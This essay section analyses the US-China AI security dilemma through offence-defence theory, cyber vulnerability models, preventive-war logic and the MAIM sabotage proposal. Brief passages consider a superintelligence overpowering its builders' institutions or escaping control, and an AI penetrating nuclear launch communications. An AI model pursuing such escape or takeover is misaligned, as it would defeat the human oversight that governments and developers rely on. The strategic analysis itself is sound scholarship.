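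When other states can tell defence from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming them. Russia's railways, for example, used a different gauge from those of its neighbours, which hindered invaders but did not help Russia invade anyone else. A state that starts buying offensive weapons also warns others that it may attack. But if attack is cheap enough, a greedy state can still attack even though others see it preparing, and a peaceful one may find defence too expensive to rely on.

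Jervis gave the offence-defence balance two meanings. One is how much a state must spend to offset a rival's spending, as in the example above. The other is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. New technology can shift the balance toward attack in one sense and toward defence in the other.

### Measuring the balance

Critics doubt that scholars can measure the balance between offence and defence, let alone use it to explain wars, because the same weapons can serve both purposes. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to protect its advancing troops.

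Charles Glaser replies that weapons need not be sorted into offensive and defensive, because what matters is how an attack would go when each side uses whatever weapons suit its purpose. In a 1998 article, Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. To classify a weapon, Glaser would compare a world in which both sides have it with one in which neither does. If attacks succeed more often when both armies have tanks, then tanks favour attack, even though defenders use them too.

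This answers the objection in principle, but it still requires predicting how a war would go, which the generals of 1914 did badly. Estimates for AI are less reliable because no two countries with advanced AI have fought each other. Glaser's comparison is still useful because analysts can apply it to one use of AI at a time.

### What an outsider can see of AI

AI is harder to count than missiles, and its purpose is harder to identify. A missile in a silo has one purpose, and by 1961 the United States knew roughly how many the Soviet Union had. The same chips can train an AI model for advertising, drug discovery or weapons design, and the same engineers can work on all three. A model that checks a bank's software for security holes can also look for holes in a foreign power grid. Chips are physical objects, but their number sets only a rough limit on what a country can do with them. A trained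 model is a file, so its owner can run one copy or many thousands, and can retrain it without changing anything a satellite would notice.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe adapted Jervis's idea to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They define distinguishability as whether outsiders can tell a military activity from a civilian one. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Warships are easy to recognise by their heavy guns and armour, and shipyards usually build them differently from cargo ships. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart by nearly all of these criteria, since both kinds of developer train models in much the same way and can switch a model to a new task quickly.

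A foreign government may therefore not know whether an AI project is military or, if it is, whether it is meant for attack or defence. A gun on a ground robot shows that the robot is military, but not whether it is meant for attack or defence.

### Why some technologies escape arms control

An arms-control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn how to defeat the other side's forces. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is hardest when a technology's military uses are difficult to tell from its civilian ones, and when both the armed forces and the civilian economy use it for many different things.

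The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship. Nuclear technology is harder to monitor, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments have accepted this partly because nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention any wider military risk.

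If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, inspectors would need to see a great deal, and their inspections would also reveal much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this group of technologies the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. They expect military AI to belong there too, because inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems that also support other forces and commercial products.

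The explanation is plausible, but the sample is small. Sixteen of the 24 technologies are easy to distinguish and widely used, which leaves only eight for the other three groups. Governments are also especially reluctant to give up a technology they use everywhere, so some treaties may have failed because governments did not want a limit rather than because of inspections. Vaynman and Volpe set such political factors aside to study the effect of technology alone. Their discussion of AI is mainly about software, whereas most proposals for inspecting AI start with chips and data centres, which are harder to hide.

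Governments may do better to restrict how AI is used than what it can do. Two states could agree not to attack hospitals' computers, for example, without limiting the AI that would make such attacks possible. But a violation would come to light only after the harm was done.

### When the country is hard to read

How ambiguous a technology looks may also depend on who owns it. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that American officials judged Chinese technology partly by how the Chinese economy worked. If a government can easily direct private firms, foreigners have more reason to fear that it will divert a civilian product to military use. Close ties between civilian and military industry have a similar effect, because an advance in one is more likely to reach the other.

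Kot traces this through American policy since the 1990s. The United States used to approve exports to Chinese civilian users and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. Officials therefore had to tell civilian users from military ones, which they found increasingly hard. Under Xi Jinping, China tried to enlist more of society in national security, and American officials came to believe that more and more Chinese companies had links to the army. The United States eventually stopped judging users one by one and restricted exports of the most advanced chips to all of China.

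On this account, China contributed to its own problem, because a policy meant to strengthen its armed forces also made its ordinary companies look threatening. This fits the security dilemma well, since Chinese leaders could have had defensive reasons for the policy even if American officials had good reason to worry about it.

The causal claim is less certain. American officials may have started to see China as hostile for other reasons and then become more suspicious of links that had existed for years, and Kot raises the possibility that the apparent effect of distinguishability is spurious. The thesis also studies only one country, and Kot warns against a false contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China. American AI companies also work for the Pentagon, and its reaction when Anthropic refused some of that work is unlikely to have convinced Chinese officials that American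 firms can freely refuse it.

### How the search for flaws helps both sides

AI already has its clearest effect on attack and defence in cyber conflict. Most software contains flaws, and some of them let intruders in. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers and users. Anyone who finds one can report it for repair or keep it for an attack. The United States and Israel used four zero-days in Windows to sabotage an Iranian nuclear plant. The search is the same for either purpose, so a foreign government that learns of it cannot infer which one is intended.

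Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides become better at searching. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two searches are unrelated, the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of whatever the attacker finds, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that still work. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally well.

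| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | About 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | About 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search a little for software flaws, they rarely find the same one, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new ways in. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both sides helps the defender, because it leaves fewer flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same pattern applies to invasions. France fortified only part of its eastern frontier before World War II, and Germany went around the forts. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

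If this is right, an AI tool that doubles everyone's ability to find software flaws could help either attackers or defenders, depending on how thoroughly people had already searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which is likely if both use similar AI models. Their simple model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers add them whenever they write new code.

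The assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find is more doubtful. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which the defender finds 90 and the attacker finds 50. If the defender fixes all 90, the attacker can expect 5 of its 50 to still work. If the defender has fixed only one in seven of the flaws it found, the attacker can expect about 44 to work. How quickly defenders fix flaws can therefore matter more than how well they search for them.

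### The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In the formula's terms, this was an attempt to raise D before A. If each side would otherwise find 50 flaws, the attacker would have 25 it could still use. If defenders used a head start to find and fix 90, the attacker would have only 5. If attackers had got the better tool first and found 90 while defenders found 50, they would have had 45.

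*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence from outside the company behind Mythos. It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This combination favours attackers, because an attacker has to turn a flaw into a working break-in, while a defender can often repair it without doing so. Demonstrating a break-in does, however, help defenders see which repairs are urgent.

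Even if a restricted release works, it delays attackers' access for only a limited time, perhaps roughly the four to seven months by which AISI estimates the best freely downloadable models lag on hacking tasks. Within that period, developers have to patch flaws and users have to install the patches to be protected, but repairs have not kept up with discovery. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports Anthropic's observation that the main constraint had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. A typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws at the time of the count. Some of the unpatched flaws may have been reported recently, so the backlog does not prove that repair is failing.

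On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak, a similar programme, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for authorised research into flaws and how to exploit them. Futurum Group reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 95 percent of a set of advanced hacking tasks, compared with 2 percent or less for standard models. Standard models may have scored lower partly because they are trained to refuse such requests. OpenAI reported that the model had found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control over the core of an operating system.

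For an American security team, the difference between defensive (Blue) and offensive (Red) work is clear, because it determines what the team may do. A Chinese official cannot check that a model released for defence stays with defenders, or that American intelligence agencies do not have it too. The repairs made with the model are more reassuring than the programme that releases it, because Chinese and American organisations run much of the same software, and neither government can use a flaw against the other once an American company has reported and fixed it.

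### Why cyber has no single balance

Software flaws are only part of cyber conflict. An intruder usually has to pass several safeguards, so a small increase in defence can offset a large increase in attacks. Suppose five independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten. A single attempt then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 1 percent chance of getting in. If AI allows 100,000 different attempts, the chance rises to about 63 percent. Two more safeguards of the same quality bring it back to about 1 percent.

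Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) is less hopeful, because an attacker needs only one working route into a system, whereas a defender has to account for all of them, and AI makes it easier to search for the weak one. Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Each extra safeguard makes one route much harder to use, but it doesn't protect a route that the defender has forgotten, and a single flaw may let an attacker bypass several safeguards at once.

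The result therefore depends a good deal on who is defending. Many attacks used to need skilled people at almost every stage, from choosing a target to writing a convincing email. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could remove this limit and lead to far more attacks. It focuses on organisations whose security is already behind. A large bank can pay for a security team that works round the clock, but a small water company usually cannot. A government that has secured its own networks may therefore still fear that a rival could attack the country's water supply.

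Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, along with 48 other claims about cyber conflict. For example, attackers can choose their target and timing, while defenders can design and monitor their own networks. Lohn identified 44 ways AI might change the balance and concluded that no single answer covers them all. People also use "balance" to mean different things, including money spent, damage done and power to coerce. A state could gain influence by threatening a rival's computers even if it rarely attacked them.

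In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security specialist Schneier admitted that he had only a vague answer when people asked whether attackers or defenders were winning on the internet. He welcomed a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that uses figures others already report to track trends in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. These trends could show whether defenders in general are gaining, but not how the United States would fare against China. According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, it makes sense to speak of a balance between attack and defence only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific opponents.

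The same brief points out that spying for defence can look like preparation for attack. An American agency might enter a Chinese network to learn what China is planning, but the same access could let it shut the network down. If Chinese technicians discover the intrusion, they have to guess whether it is meant for spying or for attack.

Governments also have to decide what to do with the flaws they find. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* modelled states that can either report flaws to software makers or keep them for attacks. In both of its models, at least one state had an incentive to keep flaws for attacks, so universal reporting was not stable. AI could weaken that incentive. If two countries' AI systems tend to find the same flaws, a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own software open to a rival that probably knows about it too.

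A hidden software flaw becomes less useful to an attacker over time, because defenders may find and fix it. If a government expects AI to help a rival fix these flaws within months, it has a reason to exploit them sooner. AI could therefore make defence easier in the long run but make striking first more tempting during the transition.

### Biology and the battlefield

Biological research is hard to distinguish from weapons work. The Soviet Union, for example, disguised its biological weapons programme as a drug company. A single pathogen can spread faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine, which gives an attacker an advantage if the aim is only to cause harm. A pathogen is much less useful for winning a war, because the epidemic could spread back to the country that started it.

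The greater danger may come from terrorists. Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably increase both the number of attacks terrorists attempt and the share that succeed, because it reduces the knowledge they need. They think physical obstacles still limit how severe the attacks would be, but they are especially unsure about biological attacks. American and Chinese leaders could both be victims, so they share an interest in defending against this threat.

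On the battlefield, a weapon's range gives some clue to its purpose. Jervis thought that weapons unable to reach far into enemy territory were more useful for defence than for attack, and short-range drones fit that description. Appearance is less helpful, since many military drones look just like civilian ones. Cheap drones also spread quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, though so far human skill has spread rather than AI.

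Numbers may affect the balance between attack and defence here, as they do in the search for software flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, an attacker can gather its forces at one weak point while the defender has to spread out. This works well when both armies are small, but as they grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to protect every point. They think the same could happen with drone swarms, but probably not with missile defence. Factories that could build millions of drones might therefore help defenders more than a small number of advanced drones would.

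The United States and China could agree completely about what short-range drones in Taiwan can do and still disagree about whether they are defensive. The drones could sink an invasion fleet but could not conquer any part of mainland China, so American planners can reasonably call them defensive. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as its own territory and may see the same drones as helping to separate the island from China.

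### A different answer for each use

Cyber conflict now resembles the situation Jervis called "doubly dangerous", at least for organisations that are slow to repair their software, because outsiders cannot easily tell defence from attack and attackers can exploit flaws faster than many defenders fix them. It is less dangerous than Europe in 1914, because most cyberattacks so far have had limited and reversible effects. If defenders come to fix flaws as fast as they are discovered, cyber conflict will become more like the milder dilemma in which defence has the advantage but still looks like attack.

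Biological weapons also fall into the worst category if judged only by the harm they can do, but they create less pressure between the two countries than that suggests, because neither government could expect to gain much by using them first. Conventional forces with AI are closer to the milder dilemma in places where defenders have plenty of short-range weapons and the two sides agree on where the border is. Long-range autonomous weapons are more threatening because they can attack deep inside a rival's territory.

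The claim that "AI favours attack" therefore gives one answer for several different areas, and may be wrong about most of them. It could also do harm if American or Chinese officials treated every advance in AI by the other country as a step towards attack. They would then be repeating the mistake of 1914 in areas where defence may have the advantage.

Using the single label still makes some sense, because a better general-purpose model improves hacking, biological research and weapons design at once, and a country cannot build one that strengthens only its defences. Jervis's point about distinguishability therefore applies to AI at least as strongly as it did to the weapons of his time. The offence-defence balance applies only to particular uses, and in cyber it could change within months.

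## Fear of a decisive lead and the temptation to strike first

The balance between attack and defence concerns existing forces, but a state may also go to war over forces its rival does not have yet. Before World War I, German generals feared that Russia's military growth would soon leave Germany unable to win, and some argued for fighting sooner. Scholars call this a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started such wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

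The United States or China could be tempted to strike first if it expected the other to gain a decisive lead in AI, meaning an advantage large enough to dominate other states and keep them from catching up.

### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. A rising state can promise not to exploit its later strength, and its leaders may mean it. But under anarchy nobody can enforce that promise once the state is strong, and its next leaders may not want to keep it.

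A simplified example shows how this can cause a war between states whose forces are evenly matched. Count everything the two states are competing for, now and in the future, as 1. The declining state expects its rival to make a breakthrough, after which it will have no bargaining power and get nothing. If it stays at peace, the most it can get is the share of the total value that it can enjoy before the breakthrough, even if its rival gives way on everything until then. If it fights, the winner takes everything for good. The declining state therefore does better to attack if

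chance of winning now − cost of war > share of total value it can enjoy before the breakthrough

Suppose these figures are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Attacking is worth 0.3 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 0.1, so it attacks. If the war also costs the rising state 0.2, that state ends up with 0.3 on average too. Both would be better off if the rising state gave the declining state 0.4 for good and kept 0.6. But the rising state could take back the 0.4 after the breakthrough, and the declining state knows that. Even if the rising state wants only security today, the declining state has reason to attack if it doubts that this will last.

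The sooner the breakthrough comes, the smaller the share of the future's value that comes before it. If a government values each year 5 percent less than the one before, the next two years are worth about 10 percent of the whole future and the next seven about 30 percent. With a breakthrough seven years away, attacking immediately is no longer worthwhile. But this only postpones the danger, because the state could attack in a later year if its chance of winning had not fallen, though it would need to know when the last safe moment was to wait until then.

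The table varies the other assumptions. Nuclear war costs 0.9 in the second and third rows, and the chance of winning is always 0.5.

| Situation | Value of attacking | Most it can get from peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Attack |
| War is certain to become nuclear | −0.4 | 0.1 | Stay at peace |
| War costs 0.2, with a 20 percent chance that it becomes nuclear | 0.16 | 0.1 | Attack |
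| War costs 0.2, with an even chance that the rival's lead is not decisive and the state keeps half of the later value | 0.3 | 0.325 | Stay at peace |

Nuclear weapons prevent this war only if the attacker sees a substantial chance that it would become nuclear. With these numbers, the state attacks if it puts that chance below about 29 percent. Doubt that the rival's lead will be decisive also discourages an attack. In the last row, the state attacks only if it thinks the lead is more than about 56 percent likely to be decisive.

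### How AI could produce a decisive lead

AI could give one country a sudden lead if AI systems took over AI research. Each generation of systems would help to build a better one, which would do the next round of research faster. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in how much engineering AI companies hand over to coding agents. More than half of the experts in a 2023 survey they cite thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

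If AI speeds up research, even a lead of a few months could become a large advantage. Suppose one country reaches the point at which AI makes research ten times faster, and its rival is six months behind. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made five years of progress at the old rate. The rival then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but its weapons and software are as outdated as five-year-old ones were before the speedup.

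In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The improvement in AI must be very sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The superintelligence must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because its developer could not safely attack or coerce a country that could still destroy its cities.

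New ideas take time to put into use, which is one reason to doubt that the improvement would be sudden. Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system might work out how to make drone swarms far more effective, Fearon writes, but people would still have to build the factories and make thousands of decisions about production and use, often while disagreeing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would put one country ahead in everything. Hacking is a partial exception because it needs no factory. Fearon accepts that a country able to disable an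 opponent's military networks while protecting its own could gain a great deal in the short run.

Espionage could also shorten a lead. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Soviet agents had obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project during the war. A trained AI model should be easier to steal than a bomb, since a thief only has to copy it.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems are based, without breaking into the systems themselves. This works only for models that outsiders can use, so a company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals much less to imitate.

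Espionage and imitation make a permanent lead less likely but do little to prevent a brief one. Chinese developers have imitated American models but are still months behind, and a few months could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Whether the leader could do anything decisive in that time depends largely on nuclear weapons.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would work even against a country with superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the country with the larger economy usually had the advantage. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, an invasion of China would still put American cities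 at risk.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of those launched in return. A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If an opponent has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The opponent can lower the odds further with decoys.

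Submarines are especially difficult to find. According to a commentary by LawAI, physics limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries through churning seawater, however capable the system that analyses it. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. However, the commentary says an advanced AI might be able to penetrate the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon thinks governments can protect these systems by isolating them more strictly from other networks and using printed code tables. He adds that damage to communications would probably be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

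A missile shield would face similar problems, since an opponent could hide bombs in the attacker's country or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

This case is persuasive for any system that resembles today's technology. It is harder to assess for superintelligence, which by definition might think of things that people have not. Fearon replies that some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, no system can predict where a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he argues that if people may imagine any power they like for AI, no sensible policy follows, and the only rational course would be to destroy all such AI work everywhere. Rendall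 and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite other writers who compare people guessing how superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

Even if Fearon is right, the transition could be dangerous. A government that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons, scatter them or loosen control over them. In a crisis, each side might also worry that the other was about to strike. Fearon considers this mutual fear a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned attack. His argument also depends on a country having arranged its forces to survive. That takes time, and rapid progress in AI would leave less of it.

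### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will dominate. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that democracies might use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and turn it into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position the US held after the Soviet Union collapsed.

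Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational and well informed. China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, because afterwards it would be too late. The United States could avoid an attack only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project or expected to win the race itself. The assumption that governments are well informed rules out the first possibility. The project would also be hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, says that foreign intelligence services could track its electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. If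 China expected to win, the race would be close and the United States might lose it.

Fear of nuclear war might not stop China from attacking. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could try a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, betting that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. This is the case in the third row of the table, where the state attacks because it thinks it can probably keep the war limited.

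A project that escaped attack would still have to keep control of its own system, which is harder in a race. Even if an American project succeeded, its victory could end the democracy the race was meant to protect, because a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also overpower the institutions of the country that built it. Congress and the courts would have no means of enforcing their decisions against the few people in charge of the system.

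If all three dangers are serious, winning the race is worth less than avoiding it, and each country would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Root (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. When the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, those risks could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI.

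The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works well against someone who wants to race because winning would be decisive, but it has less force against a government that expects AI to bring only economic growth and better weapons. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this ordinary competition from a race to superintelligence, and they think outsiders could tell the two apart because a superintelligence project would need enormous dedicated facilities. That is doubtful, since companies already build enormous data centres for commercial models and could use them to develop superintelligence. China might therefore fear a race to dominance when the United States was only trying to sell better software.

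### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to attack a project that threatens to dominate them, but they want to use that expectation to keep the peace. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which each great power would let the others know that it was able and willing to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. It might secretly degrade a rival's training runs, hack its data centres or, in the extreme, bomb them. Governments that expected this response would not make the attempt.

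The proposal is partly a prediction that governments would act this way even if nobody had recommended the policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a government would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival whether or not the rival controlled it. The threat to act is meant to prevent loss of control as well as conquest. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines it with keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and with continued competition between the great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions, so that readers can test each part.

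The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Mazarr thinks the comparison is backwards. In his view, the superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first official policy.

To use the threat, a government would need to know how close its rival was to superintelligence, and false alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any given month there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is on the verge of a breakthrough, and that an intelligence service detects nine in ten real cases but also raises an alarm in one in ten of the other months. Only about 16 percent of its alarms would be genuine, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be acting on a false one.

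Even with better intelligence, governments would still have to decide how much progress by a rival justifies an attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, warns that nobody would know when a rival's programme had reached the critical moment. Each government would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The decision is harder if a rival's AI improves a little every month, because no single month's progress justifies a war, but a government that never acts has no deterrent.

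It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of what strategists expected. AI may make such operations more powerful, a possibility Sulmeyer also considers. A victim could still restore its data from backups and resume training, so the attacker might have to repeat the sabotage, with some risk of escalation each time.

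A threat of sabotage could speed up the race. A country that reached superintelligence before a rival attacked might be able to block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry and to hide its work. Each side's preparations to stop the other would also look like preparations for war.

MAIM might work better in a milder form, with governments using limited, secret sabotage to delay an unusually reckless project. Secrecy would let the victim avoid retaliating in public. But a government cannot deter others with an ability it keeps entirely secret, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack on its armed forces.

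Mazarr wants the two countries to keep investing so that neither falls far behind, to gather better intelligence on each other's AI programmes and to promise not to attack them. Most of all, he wants both countries to become less vulnerable by spreading out and protecting data centres and preparing power grids, hospitals and other services for AI-enabled attacks. A promise not to attack has the same weakness as a promise not to exploit a lead, and Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough. Protection does not depend on trust, and it both lowers an attacker's chance of success and makes falling behind less dangerous.

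### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan, which China claims, make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States has long helped the island defend itself. Rendall and colleagues therefore worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The commitment problem would give Chinese leaders a reason to attack Taiwan sooner if they expected American AI to make the island impossible to take ten years from now. An attack that destroyed or closed Taiwan's chip factories would also slow American AI. Restrictions on chip sales to China could strengthen the temptation, because China would lose less from a shutdown if it already could not buy the most advanced chips.

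TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 players, who were former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the team representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had gone up. The ruling shows that the people who run such exercises take the link between export bans and invasion seriously, but it is not evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

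Destroying the factories would be a poor way to stop an imminent breakthrough, since American companies would keep the chips they already had. It would make more sense for a government that expected to lose the race over several years, but that government would also have time for safer responses, such as building its own factories. Seizing the factories would be little better than destroying them, because they rely on foreign machines, materials and expertise that China could not count on after an invasion.

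China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and a decision to invade would depend mainly on politics and the military balance. AI could affect that balance more directly than it affects the supply of chips. Fearon is sceptical about decisive leads over nuclear powers, but he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, though the United States could reduce the danger by spreading out and hiding its own missiles. Fearon also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

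### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. RAND's later study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers attacks meant to secure AGI's advantages as well as attacks meant to deny them to a rival. The leading country might therefore strike too, for example to stop a rival from catching up.

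Rendall and colleagues cite the working paper when they explain why an attack seems unlikely for now. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and many policymakers regard it as science fiction. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. However, Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to keep the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage, and that a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

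The risk therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the disarming strike was technically impossible. Sarah Kreps also argues in the volume that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, disagrees because speed encourages developers to cut corners. Openness could also backfire, because a side that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead would know when to attack.

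*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants worked out an American response to an imagined crisis over advanced AI. Those who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This does not prove that the belief caused the preference, because people who already preferred tough policies may have been readier to believe in such an advantage. The result still fits the worked example, in which a state attacks only if it considers the rival's lead likely to be decisive.

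Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also think that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous. Like Mazarr, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, without requiring the United States to win the race or slow it down.

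Mazarr sees little sign that either government currently expects a sudden defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The commitment problem does apply to AI, because neither country can guarantee how it would use a much more powerful system. This should tempt them to attack, but the temptation is weak as long as nuclear deterrence holds and leaders expect progress to be gradual. It would grow quickly if leaders stopped expecting gradual progress, even if they were wrong.

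Discussing RAND's findings, the newsletter Import AI asked whether it is better for government advisers to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become or to say little and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Leaders who do not take superintelligence seriously have no reason to start a war over it, but they also have no reason to negotiate limits on it. If advisers persuade them that it would be decisive but not that it could escape its builder's control, they may decide that they have to get it first or stop whoever is about to.

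## Export controls and China's response

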